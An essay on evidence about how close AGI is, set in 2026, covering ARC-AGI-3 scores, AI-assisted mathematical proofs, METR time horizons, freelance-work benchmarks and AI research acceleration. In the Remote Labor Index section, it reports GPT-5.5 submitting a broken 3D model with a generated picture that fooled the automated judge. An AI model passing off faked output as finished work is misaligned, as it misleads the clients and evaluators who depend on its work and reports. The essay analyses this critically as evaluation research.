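ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a player learns an unfamiliar game. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment, work out what the objects do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and the designers threw out levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 attempts.

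The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, published 25 of the games and kept 110 private. It made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

The foundation often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, in the sense that each game can be solved by at least some people. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the test only if at least two of them finished every level. A typical person can't solve all the games. OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

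The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, its score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. The baseline is roughly the median among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. In a game with five levels, the first counts for one fifteenth of the score and the last for a third.

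When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. That score means the best models of the time could hardly play, though not that Claude had a two-hundredth of a person's ability. An AI would score about 0.5% if it matched the baseline on the first level of one game in thirteen and finished nothing else.

### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness on the 55 private games used for testing commercial models, and 99.9% on the same games with a harness called the Provider Adapter. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and compacts the record when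 it gets long.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its staff found that the software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again, and that it deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move and had only her own brief notes would also play worse. When the staff kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

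ARC Prize's results for Astra at different levels of reasoning effort fit this explanation.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort beat Astra with the standard harness and maximum effort by 34 points. Oddly, Astra with the standard harness also scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort. One likely reason is that a model with its private reasoning switched off does its thinking in its visible reply, which is the part the standard harness lets it keep.

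So the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is mostly due to memory within a game. The lower figure is the fair one for comparing Astra with other models. TNW admits that its early coverage put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The higher figure is more informative about whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. The foundation had worried about harnesses that contain human strategies for particular games. With one such harness, Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The adapter contains no such strategies, only features that OpenAI also uses in its ordinary products.

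With the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had treated action efficiency as a measure of learning efficiency. Before the launch, the foundation's designers thought people would still use fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

This is a serious problem for Bouchard's second premise. In the comments on the essay, Bouchard called nearly all benchmarks meaningless as signs of progress towards AGI, "with perhaps the sole exception of the ARC-AGI benchmarks". *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* (2025) had also cited models' failures on the first two ARC tests as evidence against near-term AGI. If Bouchard counts those failures as evidence, Astra's success has to count too. Astra's skills plainly changed while it played, even though its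 parameters were fixed.

The third premise also looks weaker. Bouchard supports it with a calculation by Ord that increasing reinforcement learning by as large a factor again would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year. That may be right, but the improvement at these games between March and September didn't take a million new data centres. OpenAI hasn't explained exactly what made Astra better at them, so we can't credit the improvement to scale alone. But it came from within the present approach, which Bouchard thought had hardly improved at generalising in ten years.

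One reason for caution about the result is that Astra may have practised on similar games. The foundation believes that companies' models had trained on many puzzles resembling those in ARC-AGI-1 and 2, by accident or on purpose. Gemini 3, for example, used the tests' own numbering of colours without being told it. A company could generate millions of practice games for ARC-AGI-3 too. The private games are unlike the public ones, which limits how much this would help, but outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data.

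The games are also small. People had about 20 minutes for each one, the same action always has the same effect, and winning a level is unmistakable. ARC Prize itself doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and says the games lack the open-endedness of the real world. Cost matters less, but the adapter run cost about $340 a game, while a human tester cost roughly $13 before bonuses.

The human testers also had practice that Astra lacked. They played about nine games in a session, so most of them had already played other games when they started each one. A model with fixed parameters retains nothing from earlier games unless someone saves its notes and gives them back.

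### An older dispute about what models can't do

Researchers had mistaken a limit of the test for a limit of the model before. *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Models solved the small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of discs grew, even when the prompt contained the correct procedure. Many people took this as proof that the models weren't reasoning.

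Alex Lawsen replied that the models had to write out every move in a limited space, and 15 discs need 32,767 moves. When he asked instead for a program that would print the moves, models could write one. He also noticed that some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no model could have passed them. His reply didn't explain the failures that came well before the space ran out, and models of that period did lose their place in long sequences.

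The dispute is now mostly of historical interest because it concerned models that are several generations old, but the question of whether writing a program to solve a puzzle counts as solving it remains open. When ARC Prize tested Astra in a separate setup where it could run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added modules for combat and for predicting where guards would walk. People weren't allowed a computer in their tests, so the scores aren't comparable, though an employer wouldn't mind if an employee wrote a program to do her work.

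### Had any language model produced a correct new idea?

Bouchard also asked in November 2025 why LLMs, after generating trillions of tokens, had not produced one correct and novel idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field. One clear case is enough to refute the premise, and mathematics is the best place to look for one because mathematicians can establish whether a result is right.

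Early results were modest. The mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help, using techniques from an unexpected area of geometry, but The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* noted that the result had not yet been peer reviewed. Progress then sped up. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an LLM had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first fairly famous problem an LLM had solved, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the decades-old Jacobian conjecture. A colleague had suggested the problem, and several independent mathematicians verified the answer (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*).

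OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem followed on 8 September. The company wrote the whole result in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) adds that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced related results a few hours earlier, building on several years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. So people had already found a promising approach to this kind of problem. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster published a stronger result of their own, but it depends on a numerical certificate that they hadn't yet released.

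On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts. These deserve less confidence as a group. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, and HeadTopics' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI-Solved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions retractions because of mistakes, without saying how many. Even if a hundred were wrong, hundreds of results would remain, and Bouchard's claim would still be false.

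### How anyone knows that the Riemann proof is right

The most famous result is also one of the best checked. The Riemann zeta function begins as the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from the negative even integers, every value of *s* at which the function is zero has a real part of exactly ½. The hypothesis matters because these zeros control how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. There are 78,498 primes below a million, for instance, and Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, gives Carl Friedrich Gauss's estimate as about 78,627. If the hypothesis is true, the error in such estimates never grows much faster than the square root of the number.

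On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released 17 million lines of Lean code without an ordinary paper. A small program called the kernel checks each line against the rules of logic, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. But a proof that passes can still mislead people if the kernel has a bug, the code assumes something it was supposed to prove, or the theorem it proves isn't the Riemann hypothesis.

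The groups that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, spent the next day checking these possibilities. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they ran the proof through several independent checkers written in different programming languages, two of which have been formally proven not to accept an incorrect argument. Before running the checkers, they extracted the proof from Alpöge's files so that malicious code in the files couldn't interfere. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files. He found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and that its theorem matched Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). On 21 November the two groups certified both the statement and the proof.

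Datta reports that another team has since cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half of one percent of the original, and also found it correct. The proof could now be wrong only through a very strange coincidence of errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November because of its rules. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that a solution must first appear in a recognised publication, wait at least two years and win general acceptance.

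*Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understands the proof. Alpöge first claimed that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this was a joke and that the true figure was about 60,000. A true theorem is still a discovery even if its proof is unreadable, though mathematicians may be disappointed if the proof teaches them little.

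### How much people contributed

Alpöge chose the problem and the general approach. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* recounts that he steered the work towards a simpler version he already understood, after which Claude "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He warned that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". The serious work began on 6 October, and he tried several approaches before a combination of methods led to a breakthrough on 15 November.

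Claude did not prove the hypothesis alone, but it did more than calculate. A supervisor who picks a student's topic and points out a promising direction deserves some of the credit, but a student who finds steps the supervisor can't follow has had new ideas. However, this account comes from Alpöge, whose employer sells Claude and went public the day before he announced the proof. Outsiders can check the proof but can't easily check who had which ideas.

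Alessandro Masullo also released an unfinished proof of about 900 pages on the same day, after more than a decade of work without AI. Datta says it has gaps. If Masullo can fill them, the problem was closer to what human mathematicians could solve than its reputation suggested, although Alpöge and Claude needed only six weeks.

An earlier, smaller result better shows what a model can do without such guidance. In August 2026 Anthropic published a finding about the zeros of the zeta function, which Claude had come across after being asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) contains the transcript of one copy of Claude that took its instructions from another copy, not from a person. Over three and a half hours and 54 messages, this copy found that the suggested method didn't work, then used the same mathematical object to reach a different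 result in a way the instructions hadn't mentioned. Two Anthropic mathematicians examined the finding. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the finding brought mathematicians no closer to resolving the hypothesis but called it AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes.

The transcript leaves out Claude's private reasoning, and Anthropic chose which session to publish. Still, abandoning a bad suggestion and finding a better use for the same idea is a large part of what research mathematicians do. Bouchard wrote that a system that can't adapt from a small amount of data can't do research as a human does. In mathematics, at least, either Bouchard's claim is false or Claude can adapt from a small amount of data.

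### Where success is harder to recognise

*Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper offers a possible reason. It argues that reasoning models do well where they already have plenty of knowledge and get exact feedback on whether an answer is right, and that people don't depend on either condition in the same way.

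Astra's later success weakens the part about knowledge, since Astra had to discover the rules of each game. It barely affects the other part, because the games and Lean both provide the quick, clear feedback that Todd says most professional work lacks. Bouchard gives the example of therapy, where there are hardly any recordings for a model to learn from. A model that could learn from a few examples would need fewer recordings, but it would still have to tell a good session from a bad one.

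The models that made these discoveries also didn't get better at mathematics by making them. Anthropic can, and probably will, train a later Claude on the Riemann proof, so later releases may retain the knowledge. Training a later model works for a theorem that many people want, but it is much less practical for what a new employee learns about one office in her first month.

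## What performance on long tasks and paid work shows

An AI system that never learns how an office works can still be useful if it is given self-contained jobs with full instructions, as a new employee can be in her first week. Researchers have tried to measure how big a job such a system can finish. The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit research group, which expresses them as time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

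The horizon measures how hard the work is, not how long the model spends on it. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays skilled people to do each task and times them. They average about five years of relevant experience, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

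Each model then attempts every task six times, and the researchers fit a curve to its successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

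The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures give a *b* of about 0.58. If the curve held at higher success rates, Claude would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. That estimate is probably an artifact of the curve, because a few broken tasks that no model can pass would be enough to flatten it. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly for this reason.

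Success half the time is a low bar, and Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it is no measure of reliability. He is mostly right, but whether a model fails depends largely on the task. GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on it for those, but would otherwise have to check everything.

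### The series and its corrections

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for five models in round numbers.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

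METR has revised its estimates more than once. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it had fitted the curves. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

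To find a model's limit, the researchers need tasks that it fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of their hardest tasks, so its true horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. Lee therefore doubts that anyone can tell whether progress sped up in early 2026.

The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Later estimates of the recent doubling time are close to four months. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates growth of tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, but expects it to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. Ord gave the same reason for expecting progress to become more expensive.

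A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The rise from GPT-4 to o1 fell mostly within this easy range, so it was less progress than the chart suggests. This objection doesn't apply to the rise since GPT-5, which was not concentrated in that range.

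### Extending the line

Suppose the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and keeps doubling at a steady rate. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so reaching tasks of that length would take

$$\log_2\left(\frac{2000}{12}\right) \approx 7.4$$

more doublings. The table gives the dates for this and two shorter lengths.

| Length of task | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
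| Working week (40 hours) | September 2026 | February 2027 |
| Working month (167 hours) | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | July 2028 | May 2030 |

The two rates give dates five months apart for a week's work and almost two years apart for a year's work. The uncertain starting point widens the range further. The horizon reaches a working year in September 2027 if it was 66 hours in February and doubles every four months, but not until February 2031 if it was 5 hours and doubles every seven months.

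Even the later date is within ten years, which is why the chart has persuaded so many people that AGI is near. But the calculation assumes the growth will continue, and it projects a 50% success rate on one kind of task.

### Why tidy software tasks may not stand for other work

METR itself gives the main reasons for caution. Its human testers are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a freelancer or new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. METR also thinks that time horizons would vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers areas beyond software, including self-driving and the operation of ordinary computer programs, and reports similar exponential trends there but very different absolute horizons.

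Most jobs are also messier than the tests. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists features of the tests that METR had acknowledged: a program can score every answer, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. A salesperson who offends a customer can't start over. METR found that models did worse on its messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

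Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Programmers are knowledge workers, and a model that could do only one-minute programming tasks wouldn't threaten their jobs, so the rise in task length to many hours removes one reason for thinking them safe. It is much weaker evidence about jobs that don't resemble the tests.

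METR has since tried to test some of that work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new measurements that include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

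### Freelance projects and office documents

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance work that clients paid for. Its 240 projects, which include product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis, took professionals more than 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The AI gets the client's brief and files. Human judges compare its work with the professional's, and it passes if they think a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

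When the index came out, the best system passed 2.5% of the projects, or 6 of the 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8%, or about 38. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 passed 6.3%. Part of the rise comes from improvements to the testing harness, which gave the newer systems more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticise the first one's work.

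Fable 5 still failed on five projects out of six. When a client wanted a new centre stone in an engagement ring, it produced a much better design than earlier models had, but the prongs were cruder than a professional would have delivered. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted a malformed 3D model along with an attractive picture it had made with an image generator.

The automated judge, which the testers had hoped would replace human judges, also accepted the faked picture. They had adjusted it until it agreed with human verdicts on older models, but it then passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects. To catch the fake, it would have had to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes, which takes the same skill that the model doing the work lacked. This is a problem for Todd's suggestion that one model can train another by grading its work, at least for work of this kind.

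On these projects, models did no worse as the human working time increased, so the results don't yield a meaningful time horizon. Transcribing a piece of music may be quick for a musician but beyond any current model, while a model may take minutes to make digital art that would take a person hours. How long a job takes a person is a good guide to its difficulty for models in software, but hardly any guide across freelance work in general.

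AI does far better on OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (2025), which covers 44 occupations whose workers earn a total of about $3 trillion a year in the United States. Professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as legal briefs and sales forecasts, that take an expert seven hours on average. Other experts compared the AI's version with a professional's without knowing which was which. At first the best model came close to matching the professionals. In later results, the experts rated the top model's work as good as or better than the professional's about 74% of the time.

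Two equally good professionals would each win or tie a little more than half of such comparisons, so 74% means that the experts generally preferred the AI's work, not that 74% of it was good enough to use. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) describe the improvement as roughly linear. This doesn't conflict with METR's exponential trend, because a percentage can't keep doubling for long.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* suggests that the look of the work may have influenced the graders. It reports that in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 beat professionals on 48% of tasks that called for slides but only 14% of plain-text tasks.

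The two benchmarks give different results mostly because they test different kinds of work. A language model can write a brief or fill in a spreadsheet directly, but to make an animation it has to operate visual software and notice when the result looks wrong. The standards also differ, since it is easier to produce a document that someone prefers to another than a finished project that a client fully accepts. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that both benchmarks use self-contained tasks, so even very high scores wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job. A lawyer who writes a brief, for example, also has to find out what her client wants, even when the client doesn't know.

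### Research on AI itself

AI research matters more than most jobs to the claim that human-level AI is near, because a machine that could do it might speed up its own development. METR tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a series of actions, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost roughly $2,500 of human work, then let each of six models spend up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 achieved an improvement of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. By METR's estimate, people would have achieved about 4% for the same money, though METR stresses that its figure for human costs is very uncertain.

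The AI companies' figures come from real work but are self-reported. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

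In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for impossible requests and broken tools. For Mythos Preview, METR's estimate of the task length at 80% success was 4 hours, 15 times the OpenAI figure.

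Part of that gap comes from measuring human time differently. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person who is new to the project, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a specialist, that could explain most of the difference from the Mythos figure. Naam's own comparison gives a 33-fold gap, but it uses a horizon projected from a general index of AI ability, because METR hadn't measured the newest models reliably.

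OpenAI's four percentages seem to partly support his other claim, that real work is improving much more slowly than the benchmarks. If they follow METR's kind of curve, the task length at which agents succeed 50% of the time rose from about 50 minutes in March to a little over 2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The length at which they succeed 80% of the time rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two bands of task length are little data for fitting a curve, but the pattern is plausible. Agents now sometimes finish work they previously couldn't, but they still fail fairly often at short jobs. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

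Anthropic gave METR 11 weeks of access to its internal data. METR's best guess was that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports these figures and explains that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the public version. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one.)

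Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff hadn't expected a large acceleration, so their conclusion is better evidence than the same conclusion from people who had predicted it. But outsiders can't check the most important step. Rodriguez says METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause, while Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. The missing pages might resolve this disagreement.

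A twofold speed-up is also some way from research without people. Suppose agents did a share *f* of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. Research would then go

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast. If the remaining tenth consists of deciding which experiments are worth doing, the speed-up stops at ten until machines can do that too. METR's failure to get one useful evaluation out of the models suggests that such judgement was still a real obstacle in November 2026.

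Whether the process speeds itself up also depends on how quickly the research gets harder. If AI doubles the pace of research, a model that needs three times as much research as the last one will take 50% longer to arrive than the last one did, while a model that needs 1.5 times as much will arrive in three quarters of the time. We can't tell from the speed-up METR measured which case is closer to the truth.

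### What self-driving cars show

On 22 November 2026, two days after Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, Elon Musk wrote that "undeniable superintelligence" had arrived. Yann LeCun replied that there were still no level 5 self-driving cars, which need no human help in any conditions, and that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. El Cronista (2026), which reported the exchange, notes that Musk didn't say which model he meant.

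LeCun's reply is a good answer to Musk, because a machine better than people at everything could drive, or at least design a car that could. The reply is weaker as evidence about models that prove theorems, because nobody trained them to drive and a driver can't take a minute to decide. The comparison with teenagers, like the earlier one with StarCraft players, also ignores what people already know when they start learning.

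Driverless cars do exist in a more limited form. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. In 2025 it reported that across 56.7 million miles, its cars had about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The company's own researchers did the analysis, but they published it in a journal, where others could examine the method.

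A self-driving car can have good safety figures and still be less capable than a human driver. Waymo chooses where its cars operate, and remote staff help when the cars meet a situation they can't handle. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving until 2022, said in October 2025 that by using such staff, companies have partly just moved the human driver out of sight. A person who drove only in a few familiar cities, with an adviser on the phone, might also have an excellent record.

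Waymo's cars need far more practice than teenagers to learn to drive, yet they do work that people used to do, so a machine can take over a job without learning from as few examples as a person does. But Waymo has worked on this one job for many years, and its cars still can't do all of it. If every occupation needed a similar project, AI could replace a great deal of labour without anyone having built AGI.

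### Why hasn't the economy changed more?

Sceptics also argue that if a machine could do almost any cognitive work for less than a worker's wage, employers would buy it, output would rise very fast, and millions of people would lose their jobs or move to new ones. None of this has happened on anything like that scale, so they conclude that no such machine exists and that one probably isn't close.

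The absence of an economic upheaval is strong evidence against the claim that AGI arrived with the first LLMs, if AGI means a machine that can do most people's jobs. If such machines had been cheap and widely available for several years, an ordinary-looking economy would be very surprising. The absence of an upheaval is only weak evidence against a forecast of AGI in the 2030s, because the economy of 2026 might look much the same whether AGI arrives in 2033 or a century from now.

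Generative AI has already had some economic effect. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that close to 53% of the population was using it within three years, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer or the internet. It also estimates the benefit to American consumers, beyond what they pay, at $172 billion a year. That is roughly 0.6% of American economic output, though most of it wouldn't appear in the official figures, which don't count the value of answers people get for free. The leading AI companies' revenue of about $100 billion a year is large for a new industry, but it is only a thirtieth of what workers in the *GDPval* occupations earn in the United States alone.

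The usual reply is that using a technology takes longer than inventing it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the time people and organisations need to change how they work. Electric motors did little for factories' productivity for decades, because owners first had to redesign buildings and train workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

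Believers in near-term AGI often borrow this argument, although Narayanan and Kapoor don't share their view. It weakens the argument from absence, because slow economic change is weaker evidence about AI's abilities if companies would have been slow to adopt it anyway. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* makes a similar point, saying that METR's results are unlikely to persuade American companies to let AI work unsupervised. But that distrust can be an accurate judgment of AI's abilities rather than a delay in adoption. If an agent gets one short job in five wrong, a manager has good reason to check everything it does.

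AGI might spread faster than electric motors did. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around the motor, but a machine that could learn a job like a new employee could use the company's existing software, read its emails and ask colleagues for help when it got stuck. The more a company has to reorganise around a system, the less that system resembles AGI in the ordinary sense. So if AGI is already here, slow adoption can't fully explain why it hasn't caused an upheaval.

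Gradual improvement could produce a similar picture. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 judgements from experienced workers on how well AI does text-based tasks from their occupations. It found broad, steady gains and little sign of sudden jumps in particular kinds of work. If that continues, the economic effects may build up slowly.

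In two settings where little stands in the way of adoption, the limit on AI's use in 2026 was mostly its ability. In the Remote Labor Index, the client only has to accept a finished file, yet the best system failed on most projects. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, at the prices customers pay, or about $600,000 over a working year. These researchers understand the technology and plainly want to use it, but their agents still couldn't finish more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks alone.

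New companies will provide a further test, since they have no old habits to change. If new accountancy firms with hardly any accountants take customers from established ones, AI was good enough and the older firms were slow to adopt it. If the new firms also have to hire accountants, and keep hiring them as the models improve, AI still can't do some part of the work.

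## What forecasts and past predictions are worth as evidence

It may be years before anyone knows whether firms without accountants can win customers. Until then, people who want to know how near AGI is often ask AI researchers or experienced forecasters for a date. Their answers are evidence only if they would probably have answered differently had the truth been different. Earlier predictions give some idea of whether they would have.

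### Scoring old predictions by one rule

Believers and sceptics both cite each other's failed predictions. To compare their records fairly, we should count a prediction from either side as right only if it came true by the stated date and in the sense its audience would naturally have understood, even if the person who made it later claims to have meant something narrower.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Machines could not do this by 1985 and still cannot.

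Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and was thinking only of reading scans. That narrower prediction is easier to defend, but it would not have justified stopping the training of radiologists, who do much more than read scans.

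In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Most people would have taken him to mean all code, because he was talking about jobs in general and went on to mention every industry, and on that reading he was wrong. That October he defended the prediction by saying it was true within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. Some listeners had understood him that way from the start, because he introduced the figure as something "we are finding". People who quote him as predicting the end of programmers are wrong, since he said programmers would still have to decide what the software should do.

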